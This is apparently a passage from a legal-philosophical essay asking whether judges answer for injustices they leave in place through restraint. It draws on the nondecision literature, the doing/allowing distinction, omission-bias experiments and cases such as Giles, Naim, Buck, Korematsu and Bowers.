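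Their example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. The school administrators there had serious grievances but kept quiet, because they knew that rural values dominated the town, that most of its leaders were not professionals, and that it traditionally settled every issue by unanimous vote. Bachrach and Baratz acknowledge that the administrators had made a decision, but the town's leaders had not made one about the grievances.

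A court could not have deferred to the town's judgment on those grievances, because the town had made none. This is a serious problem for the defense of deference. The legislature may always have the legal power to act, but much of the democratic appeal of deference comes from the idea that elected representatives have weighed the question and answered it.

The residents' lawsuit and the campaign against Mississippi's voting ban have made the ban a public issue, so it is not a pure case of a nondecision. But the people it affects most cannot threaten to vote a legislator out, one of the main ways groups force a question onto the agenda.

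The reply has a limit, because courts have limited agendas too. The Supreme Court mostly chooses its own cases, and *Why Liberals and Conservatives Flipped on Judicial Restraint* points out that which cases it chooses depends on who holds the majority. A lawsuit needs fewer supporters than a bill, so some grievances that never reach a legislature will reach a judge, but others will reach neither.

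### Whether anyone can observe a nondecision

A nondecision is something that does not happen, which makes it hard to tell a suppressed question from one that hardly anyone cares about. Bachrach and Baratz expected this objection and conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but they argued that researchers can observe the underlying grievance and the values and procedures that work against it.

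Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, replied that the necessary data are difficult or impossible to gather, and that what researchers can collect does not show who holds power. He also complained that Bachrach and Baratz had stretched the concept so far that any victory by a decision-maker seemed to count as a nondecision. In later work on Baltimore, they even counted a business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision, on the ground that it helped keep middle-class and militant Black residents divided. If both opposition and support can count as suppression, it is hard to imagine evidence against the theory.

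The study of Springdale also contains evidence on the other side. Wolfinger notes that it describes a local club that pressed the village board to act. When a proposal had enough support, the board gave way because it feared a rival slate of candidates. People thought to be powerful sometimes stay silent too. In Seattle, a researcher found that most of the businessmen with the greatest reputation for influence favored a "right-to-work" law, which would have limited compulsory union membership. They were afraid to support it publicly, and it failed.

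Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, objects that the concept of a nondecision fails to separate covert control from a general bias in the system. The difference matters for courts because a committee chair who quietly blocks a repeal has used the power of office, so a court that defers is at least deferring to someone's choice. If no one in office ever thought of the repeal, there is no choice for the court to defer to.

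These objections seriously weaken the case for using nondecisions to measure who runs a city, but a critic of restraint needs to show only that a particular law is unlikely to come up for reconsideration. One can check this by counting the bills legislators have introduced, seeing whether any came to a vote, and looking at similar places. Wolfinger himself cites a suggestion that comparing places might reveal nonevents. For example, Virginia's recent moves to change its own voting ban make it harder to attribute Mississippi's inaction to a lack of interest in the issue.

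### A test for particular cases

To judge what deference will preserve, we can first identify the incumbent decision-maker, which may be a legislature, a president, or, on Sutherland's view, the people acting through a constitutional amendment. We can then find how long people have lived under the measure and estimate the chance that the incumbent will revisit it within a given period, such as ten years. The best guides to that chance are past bills and votes, the number of bodies that must agree, and whether the people affected can vote.

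If the measure is old and the incumbent is unlikely to revisit it, deference will probably preserve both the incumbent's power and the social status quo. If the measure is new, deference still protects the incumbent's power, but society will usually change. If the measure is old but the incumbent may well revisit it, the critic's causal claim is weak.

A court that defers to the Mississippi legislature may help keep society the same or let it change, depending on the law. The state's felony voting ban is old and the legislature seems unlikely to revisit it, so a court that defers on the ban helps keep the electorate as it is. The state's law on age checks for social media is recent, so a court that defers on it lets the legislature change how Mississippians use the internet.

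## Whether not acting is a choice one answers for

A judge can often foresee what deference will preserve, and critics infer that the judge answers for it. They assume that whoever picks an option answers for its result, but on that premise too many people would be to blame. Philosophers have long debated when people answer for what they let happen, and their work helps to narrow the premise.

### Doing harm and allowing it

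Most people think it is worse to harm someone than to let the same harm happen. The philosopher James Rachels challenged this in 1975 with a pair of cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* treats as the classic example. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and doesn't save him. Rachels designed the cases to differ only in that Smith kills and Jones lets die. Jones seems no better than Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, and that if ordinary killings are worse, something else must make them so.

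Other philosophers have disputed both the comparison and the conclusion. Frances Kamm thinks that if a death would bring the child back to life, we could kill Smith for this purpose but not Jones. Shelly Kagan objects that a factor may make no difference in one pair of cases and a large difference in another, because moral factors need not add up like numbers.

Warren Quinn argues that the distinction between doing and allowing harm is mainly about justification. Doing harm takes stronger reasons to justify, but an unjustified killing and an unjustified letting die may be equally bad. Quinn compares this with privacy, where the police can enter a home for reasons that would not excuse an ordinary citizen, yet an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a citizen's. On this view, a judge needs weaker reasons for leaving a bad law alone than a legislator needs for passing one,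 but still needs reasons. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (not the law dean who criticized Sunstein) wrote that only a muddle could make "I could have prevented it, but I did not" seem like having had nothing to do with the matter.

It is not always clear whether a court's restraint does harm or allows it. Philippa Foot counted starting a harmful sequence of events, or keeping one going that would have stopped, as doing harm. She counted removing an obstacle to the sequence, or failing to stop it, as allowing harm. The Supreme Court failed to stop Mississippi's voting ban when it declined to hear *Hopkins*. When it paused the order restricting immigration stops around Los Angeles, it removed an obstacle, which is still allowing harm on Foot's account. But Fiona Woollard argues that removing an obstacle can amount to doing harm if the obstacle belongs to the victim. A court order arguably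 belongs to the people it protects, and if so, pausing it needs more justification than declining to hear a case.

### When people answer for an omission

Everyone fails to prevent many harms, usually without being blamed. People usually blame someone for an omission only if that person could have prevented the harm, knew or should have known about it, and had a duty to act. A parent who does not feed a child meets all three conditions. Leavens (1988) explains that criminal courts have traditionally punished a failure to act only where the person had a legal duty to prevent that specific harm. Leavens calls this limit artificial and unfair, arguing that the test for omissions should reflect the fact that the crimes in question forbid causing certain harms.

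Judges usually have the ability to act. A court can forbid officials to enforce a statute, although a single Supreme Court justice has only one vote in nine. Judges usually know the consequences too, since the lawyers on each side describe them. The justices who turned down *Hopkins* almost certainly knew that people who had finished their sentences would remain unable to vote. They may have been much less sure whether the Constitution forbids this. Such uncertainty is a reason to wait, much like the one Justice Kavanaugh gave in the AR-15 case.

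Duty is the hardest condition for holding someone responsible for not acting. A trial judge generally has to rule on a case properly before the court, whereas the Supreme Court can refuse most appeals. But a duty to rule doesn't require ruling for a particular side. If Mississippi's ban is cruel and unusual punishment, judges who uphold it fail in their duty as judges and share responsibility for it. If the Constitution permits the ban, they had no legal duty to end it, however unjust it is. Similarly, a juror who acquits a probably guilty defendant for lack of proof has done what the role requires, even if the juror foresees another crime. So a critic who holds judges responsible for the ban has to show that it is unconstitutional or argue that judges have duties beyond the law.

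### Whether a government can fail to act

Sunstein and Vermeule (2006), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that the distinction between acts and omissions means little for governments, even if it matters for private individuals. They begin with studies of deterrence, one of which estimated that each execution prevents about eighteen murders. Other scholars have attacked these studies, and Sunstein and Vermeule do not vouch for the estimate, but they ask what would follow if it were true.

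Suppose a government can choose between two packages of policies against murder, identical except that one includes the death penalty. If executions deter murder, the package without them leads to more deaths. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that officials who pick that package have chosen a policy, even if they only left old laws in place, because some package is always in force. The same is true of a court. When a homeowner sues a factory over air pollution and loses, the court has given the factory a right to pollute.

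Sunstein and Vermeule then consider why the distinction might matter for private people:

- People who do harm tend to show a worse character than people who merely fail to help.
- A general duty to help would take away much of everyone's liberty.
- A legal system could not cope with tracing the consequences of every omission.

They think these reasons lose their force for officials, who can't complain that enforcing the law infringes their liberty. They imagine an absolute monarch who has written the whole criminal law and then, when subjects kill one another, claims the same freedom not to intervene that a private person has.

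The argument rules out one bad excuse, but a judge is not much like the monarch, who made all the rules. A judge inherits most of them and shares power with other officials. If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, the government as a whole answers for the policies it keeps, but we would still have to decide how to divide that responsibility among its members. The third reason on their list also still applies to courts to some extent, since they accept that judges have a limited capacity to supervise what other officials fail to do. They also write that rejecting the distinction "only begins the analysis", because one still has to compare the policies.

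Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required*, accepts that governments are special moral agents but denies that this point applies to criminal punishment as it does to regulation. A state that fails to deter a murder does not aim at the victim's death, whereas an execution is a purposeful killing. Sunstein and Vermeule therefore also have to give up the distinction between purposeful wrongdoing and wrongdoing that is only reckless or knowing, a step Steiker finds much less convincing. Executions are punishments too, and punishments can be unjust in ways that other killings are not. Without such limits, she argues, the theory does not rule out more brutal punishments, or harming an offender's innocent relatives, if that would deter enough crime. Another reply, *Killing in Good Conscience*, similarly objects that the argument would justify any injustice by the state that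 was expected to prevent greater injustice.

Steiker's reply is strong against the conclusion about the death penalty, but it helps defenders of judicial restraint less. By Steiker's distinction, a judge who leaves the voting ban in force without wanting anyone to lose the vote does something less grave than the drafters of 1890, who set out to exclude Black voters. But the judge still acts knowingly, and people can be blameworthy for harm they knowingly allow.

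### *DeShaney v. Winnebago County*

American constitutional law treats state inaction very differently from the way Sunstein and Vermeule do. In 1982 the social services department of Winnebago County, Wisconsin, began receiving reports that a father was beating his son, Joshua DeShaney. The county took custody of the boy for a few days in January 1983, then returned him. Over the following months a caseworker visited the home and recorded suspicious injuries, but the county did not remove Joshua. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage.

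Joshua and his mother sued the county for depriving him of liberty without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids. In 1989 the Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the amendment limits what the state may do to people and does not guarantee them protection from one another. The state must protect someone it holds against their will, as in a prison, but Joshua was in his father's custody when he was beaten. Rehnquist added that the people of Wisconsin could make the state liable through ordinary legislation.

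Justice William Brennan answered in dissent that the county had acted. It had set up a system to which neighbors, doctors and police were supposed to report suspected abuse, and those who reported it were likely to think the county was dealing with it. Joshua may therefore have been worse off than if the county had offered no protection. This is a better argument than the general point that governments always choose among policies, because it identifies something the county did to Joshua.

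The county knew Joshua was in danger and could have removed him. The only serious dispute was whether it had a duty to act, and the majority looked for that duty only in the Constitution. One can accept the ruling and still think the caseworker and the county were gravely at fault, because a moral duty can come with a job even where the Constitution imposes none. Sunstein and Vermeule take roughly this view. They explain decisions like *DeShaney* largely by judges' limited ability to enforce such duties, although Rehnquist relied mainly on the amendment's wording and history.

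The ruling was itself an act of restraint, since the Court left the question of liability to Wisconsin's legislators. The justices had a reason for caution, because social workers who remove a child too early can wrong the family, and a rule that penalized only failures to remove would push them toward early removal. In *Town of Castle Rock v. Gonzales* (2005), the Court went further and held that a woman could not sue a Colorado town whose police had failed to enforce a restraining order against her husband, who killed their three daughters. That decision is harder to defend as deference to another decision-maker, because a judge had already ordered the husband to stay away.

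### Experiments on inaction and existing arrangements

Even where there are good reasons for not acting, people may find them more persuasive than they should. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, Ritov and Baron (1990) asked subjects to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Subjects gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Anyone who wanted only to keep the child alive should have accepted any rate below 10 in 10,000, but most answered well below 9. They were even more reluctant when told that the deaths would occur in a "risk group", although no test could identify its members and the overall risk was the same.

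Psychologists use the term "omission bias" for a tendency to prefer harm through inaction to equal or lesser harm through action. The bias is not universal. In a related experiment, 33 subjects read about John, who either stays silent while a rival chooses a salad dressing that will make the rival ill, or recommends the dressing to him. Ten subjects thought recommending it was worse, none thought silence was worse, and 23 saw no difference. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, question whether the vaccination studies show omission bias at all.

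Status quo bias is the tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing one. In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) told subjects that they had inherited money and could put it into a moderate-risk company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. Some read a neutral version, while others read that much of the money was already in one of the four. Subjects chose an option much more often when it was the existing investment, even though the instructions said that switching costs were insignificant. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found a substantial bias in university faculty's choices of health and retirement plans.

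*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a study of California electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2% chose to keep it and 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3% chose to keep it and 5.8% chose the first group's service. Some customers may have adapted their homes or businesses to the service they had, so the investment experiment is clearer evidence of bias.

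People can usually keep what they have by doing nothing, so choosing to keep it could reflect either a bias toward the status quo or a bias toward inaction. Ritov and Baron (1992), in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases*, separated the two with scenarios in which a change would happen unless somebody acted to stop it. Subjects preferred inaction even though it brought change, and they reacted more strongly to bad outcomes that came from action. Ritov and Baron found no status quo bias in a task that did not require anyone to act. They concluded that a bias toward inaction explains at least part of what looks like attachment to the status quo.

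The experiments matter for critics of judicial restraint because, if judges share these tendencies, their restraint may come from a reluctance to intervene at least as much as from a fondness for existing arrangements. A judge who is reluctant to intervene would also let a new law overturn old practices. But the subjects were not judges, and most of the choices were hypothetical. Judges also have to hear the other side and usually have to give reasons.

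### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord propose a way to check for status quo bias in judgments about whether a change would be good. It works for anything that can go up or down. One of their examples is the length of healthy human life:

1. Someone proposes to lengthen it, and a critic says that the overall consequences would be bad.
2. Ask the critic whether shortening it would be good.
3. If the critic says that this would be bad too, the critic is treating the present length as better than anything slightly above or below it.
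4. Most possible values of a quantity are not the best in their neighborhood, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were. The critic now owes a reason for thinking so.
5. If the critic has none, we have grounds to suspect status quo bias.

The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to applying this test to its own position. After expressing many worries about longer lives, it wondered whether lifespans had already grown too long. It then said it would not favor reducing them, but did not consider the present average ideal either. Bostrom and Ord complain that the council owed an explanation at that point and instead dropped the subject.

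A critic can often give a reason for keeping things as they are. Making everyone four inches taller might bring no benefit, and it would mean adapting clothes, buildings and vehicles designed for people of present heights. Such transition costs can justify keeping an arrangement that nobody would choose from scratch. Bostrom and Ord give America's reluctance to adopt the metric system as another example. But they point out that these costs occur only once, while the benefits of a change may be permanent.

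Risk is a second reason. If a change might bring a small gain or a very large loss, it may be prudent to leave things alone. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because a change can also turn out better than expected.

Reliance is a third consideration, and Bostrom and Ord do not discuss it. People who have saved for retirement under one set of pension rules have a complaint if the rules change the year before they retire, even if the new rules are better on average. Robert Bennett's child custody example gives some support to the same point. A government can often meet this objection by giving notice or applying the new rule only to future cases.

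Because transition costs are easy to exaggerate, Bostrom and Ord add a second version of the test. Suppose that a pollutant is about to shorten healthy lives, and that doctors can offset it by slowing the aging process. Most people would want them to. Years later, the pollutant is about to disappear, which will let people live longer than they do today. Hardly anyone would want to keep the pollutant to prevent that. If so, longer lives must be worth having despite the transition costs, which is a strong reason to slow aging even if there had never been a pollutant.

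### Bias or prudence

A preference for inaction is prudent when it rests on facts about the change, such as its costs, its dangers or the plans it would upset. Those facts would still count if somebody else had to act. They can also matter less over time, so a prudent person can usually say what would make the change acceptable. Kavanaugh's statement in the AR-15 case partly meets this standard, because he said what he was waiting for and roughly how long he expected to wait. Inaction looks more like bias when the only remaining argument for an option is that it already exists or that choosing it requires no action.

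Mississippi's voting ban is hard to defend under Bostrom and Ord's test. Someone who thinks that both a longer and a shorter list of crimes would be worse has to explain why the present list is right despite its racist origins. Registering more voters would cost little, other states have already tried restoring the vote, and few people have made plans that depend on others being unable to vote. But the test compares only consequences, and it applies to Mississippi's legislators as much as to its judges, so it cannot settle which of them should end the ban.

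## Cases in which courts held back and an injustice continued

Critics of judicial restraint usually argue more from history than from moral philosophy. They point to cases in which the US Supreme Court held back and people went on living under laws that almost everyone now condemns. Six cases come up especially often. The justices declined to decide two of them, on voting and interracial marriage, and deferred to the government in the other four, on sterilization, the flag salute, the wartime removal of Japanese Americans, and gay sex.

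### Black voters in Alabama

Jackson Giles, a Black man who worked as a janitor in Montgomery's federal courthouse, voted there from 1871 to 1901, according to Pildes's *Democracy, Anti-Democracy, and the Canon*. In 1901 Alabama adopted a new constitution, which the president of its convention said was meant "to establish white supremacy in this State." Men who registered before 1903 needed only to show good character or family military service, and they stayed on the rolls for life. Later applicants faced much harder tests of literacy, employment or property. Giles complained that registrars were enrolling white men under the easy test and turning away qualified Black men. He asked a federal court to declare the scheme void and order the registrars to enroll him and more than 5,000 others in his county. Booker T. Washington, the Black educator who publicly advised accepting segregation,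 secretly paid for the lawsuit.

In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the U.S. Supreme Court refused relief to Giles, who said Alabama's voter registration scheme was a fraud. Justice Holmes, who would dissent in *Lochner* two years later, wrote for a majority of six and gave two reasons. If Giles was right, a court could not join in the fraud by adding another name to the lists. And if most white people in Alabama intended to keep Black people from voting, "a name on a piece of paper will not defeat them." Holmes said relief would have to come from the people of the state or from the political branches in Washington. He expressly gave no opinion on whether the scheme was constitutional. Foner, in *The Court*, objects that Holmes ignored the point at issue, which was who counted as the people of Alabama.

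Giles then sued for damages and lost in both Alabama's supreme court and the U.S. Supreme Court. Congress did not help either. As Pildes recounts, the House of Representatives had overturned more than 30 southern elections between 1869 and 1900 because of fraud or violence against Black voters. But in 1904, about a year after the Court had told Black voters to turn to Congress, a House committee said that such questions belonged in the courts. The committee was responding to a losing candidate in South Carolina who had challenged that state's new constitution.

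Alabama had about 181,000 eligible Black voters in 1900, but only about 3,000 were registered after the new rules took effect. Sixty-two years after *Giles*, Congress intervened with the Voting Rights Act of 1965 and sent federal officials to register voters. Within about two years, the share of Black adults registered in Alabama rose from 19% to 52%.

Holmes's worry about enforcement was reasonable, and the legal historian Michael Klarman doubts that a ruling for Giles would have changed much. Pildes answers that white opinion was more divided than Holmes assumed. Alabama's constitution won only 57% of the vote, and it would have lost without twelve counties with large Black populations. Some of those counties reported three times as many votes in favor as they had eligible white men. This is good evidence that the constitution lacked solid support, but weaker evidence that its white opponents,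 many of whom feared for their own votes, would have helped enforce a ruling for Black voters. Still, the Court could have declared the scheme unconstitutional without ordering officials to register anyone, and the House committee would then have lost its excuse.

### Interracial marriage

In November 1954, six months after *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court refused to hear the appeal of Linnie Jackson, a Black woman whom Alabama had convicted over her relationship with a white man. Three justices had voted to take her case, one fewer than the Court's rules require. *Race, Marriage, and the Law of Freedom* (Wallenstein, 1994) reports that she went to prison.

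A similar case reached the Supreme Court the next year. Han Say Naim, a Chinese sailor, had married a white woman in North Carolina, and the couple had settled in Virginia. When the marriage failed, a Virginia judge annulled it under the state's Racial Integrity Act of 1924, which barred white people from marrying people of other races. Naim had applied for an immigrant visa as the husband of an American and needed the marriage to be valid, so he asked the justices to strike down the act.

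The U.S. Supreme Court could turn Jackson away at its discretion, but the law at the time obliged it to decide appeals like Naim's unless they raised no substantial federal question. One justice's clerk wrote that he did not think the Court could honestly say Naim's appeal raised none. Instead of deciding the appeal, the justices sent the case back in a one-paragraph order, *Naim v. Naim* (1955), saying that the record did not make the couple's ties to Virginia clear enough. Virginia's highest court refused to reopen the case. In March 1956 the justices dropped the matter, explaining that Virginia's answer left the case without a properly presented federal question. Seidman points out in *Online Alexander Bickel symposium* that the effect on Naim was the same as if they had upheld the law.

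The ban on interracial marriage lasted another eleven years. Virginia convicted Richard and Mildred Loving in 1959 for marrying, and its highest court cited *Naim* against them in 1966 (Lew 2024, *A Less than Perfect Union*). The Supreme Court struck down all such bans in *Loving v. Virginia* in 1967. Ronald Dworkin, in *The New York Review of Books*, counts the jailing of couples in the meantime as a harm caused by the delay.

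Kreis (2016) reports in *Marriage Demosprudence* that fourteen state legislatures repealed their bans on interracial marriage in the fifteen years before *Loving*. Sixteen states kept theirs, including every state of the former Confederacy. Kreis also argues that courts helped bring about the repeals, beginning with a 1948 ruling in which California's supreme court struck down that state's ban. If so, the repeals cannot be credited to legislatures alone.

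### Whether *Naim* protected the schools

The usual explanation for *Naim* is that the justices feared for school desegregation. Dorr (1998), in *Principled Expediency*, examined their papers and found plenty of support for this. Clerks to three justices warned that the timing was bad. One of them wrote that it would be wise to "duck this question for a time," but still advised taking the case because the Court was obliged to decide it. Justice Felix Frankfurter read his colleagues a memorandum saying that a ruling against the ban would seriously hinder the order on schools that the Court had issued that May. (Wallenstein attributes the memorandum to Justice John Marshall Harlan, but Dorr found a copy with Frankfurter's handwriting on it.)

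People outside the Court had the same fear. According to teaching materials from Oxford University Press, Thurgood Marshall, who had argued *Brown* for the NAACP, wanted to focus on desegregating schools. Philip Elman, a government lawyer who thought Virginia's law clearly unconstitutional, also advised waiting. Southern politicians were telling voters that integrated classrooms would lead to interracial marriage, and a ruling for Naim would have seemed to prove them right.

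But the justices split five to four, both at their first vote and at their last. Chief Justice Earl Warren, who had written *Brown* and had as much reason as anyone to protect it, wanted to hear the case. He had a clerk draft a dissent, which he never published, calling the dismissal "completely impermissible." Naim's lawyer, David Carliner, thought there was nothing left to endanger, since the Court had already decided *Brown* and told the schools to comply with "all deliberate speed." The justices also ruled on other inflammatory questions about race that same November, when they ordered the desegregation of public beaches and golf courses.

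Dorr reports that Frankfurter also wanted to confine *Brown* to education, and that he urged a fellow judge not to say anything that would let people read it as covering interracial marriage. So he might have opposed hearing *Naim* even if the schools had been calm. Lew suggests that the justices were also influenced by how little public sympathy they saw for a Chinese immigrant in a broken marriage with a white woman. That may be right, but the memoranda Dorr quotes are about timing and procedure.

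Nobody can say how much worse the resistance to *Brown* would have been if Naim had won, but it was severe anyway. In the month the Court dropped the case, about a hundred southern members of Congress signed a declaration against *Brown*. Ten years after that ruling, only about one Black child in a hundred in the former Confederacy went to school with white children. One can read this as proof that the Court gained nothing by waiting, or that desegregation was too fragile to survive another shock. Sunstein, in The New Republic, sees nothing dishonorable in avoiding a ruling that might be futile or do harm. Delgado (2012), in *Naim v. Naim*, nominates the case as one of the Court's worst and calls the Court's reluctance shortsighted and cruel.

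The fear was sincere and had a basis in fact, but there is little evidence that holding back helped the schools. It certainly harmed couples, who had no say in the trade-off the justices made.

### Sterilization, removal and gay sex

In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Virginia wanted to sterilize Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, because it considered her, her mother and her baby "feebleminded." The Court allowed it, eight to one. Holmes, again writing for the majority, accepted the legislature's view that such traits were hereditary and the state courts' findings about Buck. Those findings were poor, as Buck's lawyer had barely contested them and Buck's daughter later made her school's honor roll.

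In *Buck v. Bell*, deference required Holmes to say only that Virginia's legislature could reasonably think its sterilization law was justified. He also wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." That remark clearly endorsed the policy, which deference alone would not have done. Virginia sterilized Carrie Buck in October 1927 and went on to sterilize about 8,000 people. Its legislature repealed the law in 1974.

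In 1942 the army ordered the removal of everyone of Japanese ancestry from much of the West Coast. The government confined about 120,000 people in camps, most of them American citizens. Fred Korematsu, born in California, refused to leave home and was convicted. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three because it was unwilling to reject the military's judgment of the danger. Frankfurter joined the majority. Carle reports from Brad Snyder's biography that Frankfurter's close involvement with the War Department should have kept him off the case.

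The ruling did little to prolong the removal, because the government had announced the day before that it would let most people return starting in January 1945. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, was more concerned about the precedent. He argued that a military order ends with the emergency, but once judges have approved it, any official who can claim an urgent need can use the principle behind it. He thought the courts should neither help enforce the order nor try to control the army. A federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction in 1983, and Congress apologized to the survivors and compensated them in 1988.

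The *Obergefell* majority used *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) as its example of the harm done when courts wait. Police had arrested Michael Hardwick in his bedroom for having oral sex with another man, a crime that carried a maximum sentence of twenty years in Georgia. Prosecutors did not pursue the charge, but Hardwick asked the federal courts to strike down the law. The Supreme Court refused, five to four. Justice Byron White wrote that judges endanger their legitimacy when they announce rights with little basis in the Constitution's text.

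States rarely prosecuted anyone under sodomy laws, but judges and employers used them as a reason to deny gay people custody of their children or a job. In the seventeen years after *Bowers*, the number of states with these laws fell from about 25 to 13, and Georgia's own supreme court struck down the law that *Bowers* had upheld in 1998. Legislatures and state courts thus did about half of what defenders of restraint would have hoped. The US Supreme Court overruled *Bowers* in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003), after Texas had fined two men $200 each under its law.

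### Frankfurter and the flag salute

Frankfurter gave the fullest defense of deference in *Minersville School District v. Gobitis* (1940). The public schools in Minersville, Pennsylvania, required pupils to salute the flag every day and expelled two children named Gobitis for refusing. Their family were Jehovah's Witnesses, who regard the salute as worship of an image. Their father asked the courts to have them readmitted without having to salute, but the Supreme Court ruled for the schools by eight votes to one, in an opinion by Frankfurter. Thousands of other Witness children were expelled after the ruling, and mobs attacked Witnesses in many towns, as Carle describes.

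Three years later the Court reversed itself in *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette*. Frankfurter dissented, and his argument is stronger than its reputation. He wrote that as a Jew he belonged to one of history's most persecuted minorities, and that if his personal views had been relevant, he would have agreed with the majority's.

Justice Frankfurter thought judges knew no more than anyone else about how to teach children loyalty to their country. He argued that a court that overrules a school board on this subject replaces one guess with another, and voters cannot remove the judges if they guess wrong. He also noted that the flag-salute rule applied to every child, not just Jehovah's Witnesses. In his view, if sincere belief excused people from general laws, judges would have to weigh each law against each belief, and they have no neutral way to do that.

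Frankfurter also worried about consistency. He had spent years attacking the judges who used the word "liberty" to strike down labor laws. If a liberal majority now used equally general words to protect the freedoms it cared about most, it would have no good answer to a later majority with other preferences. In a 1943 memorandum to Justice Hugo Black, which Dorr quotes, he predicted that people's rights would then vary "according to the makeup of the Court." Later events partly support him. The Court recognized a right to abortion in 1973 and withdrew it in 2022, after its membership had changed.

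Finally, he believed that a freedom is safer when citizens have persuaded one another to respect it. This was Thayer's old argument that legislators stop feeling responsible for the Constitution when they expect judges to take care of it.

The flag-salute cases are a hard test of that last belief. After *Gobitis*, West Virginia's board of education adopted a new statewide salute requirement in 1942 and copied much of the justification from Frankfurter's opinion. Congress declared that year that standing at attention shows full respect for the flag, but this did not bind the schools. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone, the lone dissenter in *Gobitis*, had argued that courts should look harder at laws that burden small and unpopular groups, because such groups have little chance of winning in a legislature. Jehovah's Witnesses were a tiny minority, and many of their neighbors considered them traitors.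 Frankfurter would reply that someone still has to decide which groups deserve this help. He was right about that, but Jehovah's Witnesses clearly qualified in 1940.

### Narrow rulings

None of the six famous cases is mainly an example of minimalism, although *Bowers* was narrow in one way, since Georgia's law covered everyone and the Court ruled only on sex between people of the same sex. Less well-known cases are better examples. In *Hirabayashi v. United States* (1943), a student was convicted of defying both the curfew for people of Japanese ancestry and the order to report for removal. The justices upheld the curfew conviction and said they did not need to consider the removal order because the two sentences ran at the same time. The order stayed in force for another year and a half.

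In *Skinner v. Oklahoma* (1942), the Court struck down a law for sterilizing repeat offenders because it covered thieves but exempted embezzlers, whose crime was much the same. The ruling saved some people from sterilization but left in place *Buck v. Bell* (1927), which allowed states to sterilize patients in institutions.

| Case | Kind of restraint | What continued | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
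| *Giles* (1903) | Declining to decide | Exclusion of Black voters in Alabama | Congress, 1965 |
| *Buck* (1927) | Deference | Forced sterilization in Virginia | State legislature, 1974 |
| *Gobitis* (1940) | Deference | Expulsion of children who would not salute | Supreme Court, 1943 |
| *Skinner* (1942) | Minimalism | Forced sterilization in state institutions | State by state, over several decades |
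| *Hirabayashi* (1943) | Minimalism | Removal from the West Coast | Federal government, January 1945 |
| *Korematsu* (1944) | Deference | Removal from the West Coast | Federal government, January 1945 |
| *Naim* (1955–56) | Declining to decide | Bans on interracial marriage | Fourteen legislatures, then the Supreme Court, 1967 |
| *Bowers* (1986) | Deference | Laws against gay sex | Legislatures and state courts, then the Supreme Court, 2003 |

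### What a list of bad endings can prove

These cases refute the claim that restraint is harmless because the political process will soon correct a bad law. One clear exception, such as *Giles*, is enough to refute a claim that general. *Giles* also shows why political correction can fail. When a law decides who may vote, telling its victims to seek relief from the voters is circular, and this would be true even if *Giles* were the only case of its kind.

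But critics often want to conclude more broadly that restraint usually protects injustice, or does so more often than intervention does. The listed cases cannot support this because critics chose them for their bad outcomes. The Supreme Court has turned away many thousands of cases and upheld many laws, and hardly anyone remembers most of those decisions.

Counting the failures of restraint and of intervention would not show which is riskier. Suppose, with invented numbers, that courts hold back 1,000 times and intervene 50 times, and that restraint ends badly 2% of the time and intervention 10%. A historian who collects every bad ending will find 20 cases of restraint and 5 of intervention, and may conclude that restraint is the greater danger, although intervention is five times as likely to go wrong.

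Defenders of restraint can also cite injustices that followed when the Court struck down laws. In *Dred Scott* (1857), the Court struck down the Missouri Compromise and held that Black Americans could not be citizens. In the *Civil Rights Cases* (1883), it struck down a federal ban on racial discrimination by railroads, theaters and inns. Congress did not enact a comparable ban until 1964, 81 years later, which is a longer interval than any in the table. When Thayer first argued for restraint, he used the majority opinion in that case as his example of a court going wrong.

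People chose these examples for the same reason critics chose theirs, so they have the same weakness. They also raise the same questions about what would have happened otherwise. Federal officials had done little to enforce the 1875 ban before the Court struck it down. In *Dred Scott*, the justices had considered a narrower ruling based on Missouri law. That ruling would have avoided the Court's broader pronouncements on slavery, but Scott would still have lost his claim to freedom.

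Successful restraint is easy to overlook. When South Carolina challenged the Voting Rights Act, the Court upheld the main provisions in *South Carolina v. Katzenbach* (1966), largely by deferring to Congress's judgment about what was necessary. That deference protected the law that finally gave Black citizens in Alabama what Giles had asked for. People remember the case as a civil rights victory and seldom as an example of restraint.

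### What a fair comparison would need

A fair comparison would select cases without regard to their outcomes. A researcher could draw a random sample of all the constitutional challenges to laws that reached the Supreme Court in a given century, including those it refused to hear. One group of readers would classify what the Court did. Another group, without knowing the result, would judge how seriously each law wronged the people subject to it. The researcher would then follow every law for the same number of years and record how many people it affected and who, if anyone, ended it.

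The second group's task is the hardest part. Most readers today would agree about *Buck* and *Naim*, partly because later courts and legislatures condemned the laws in those cases. They would disagree about abortion or guns, where some people see an injustice in what others consider a right. It would be most honest to report the results under more than one moral standard and see whether they differ.

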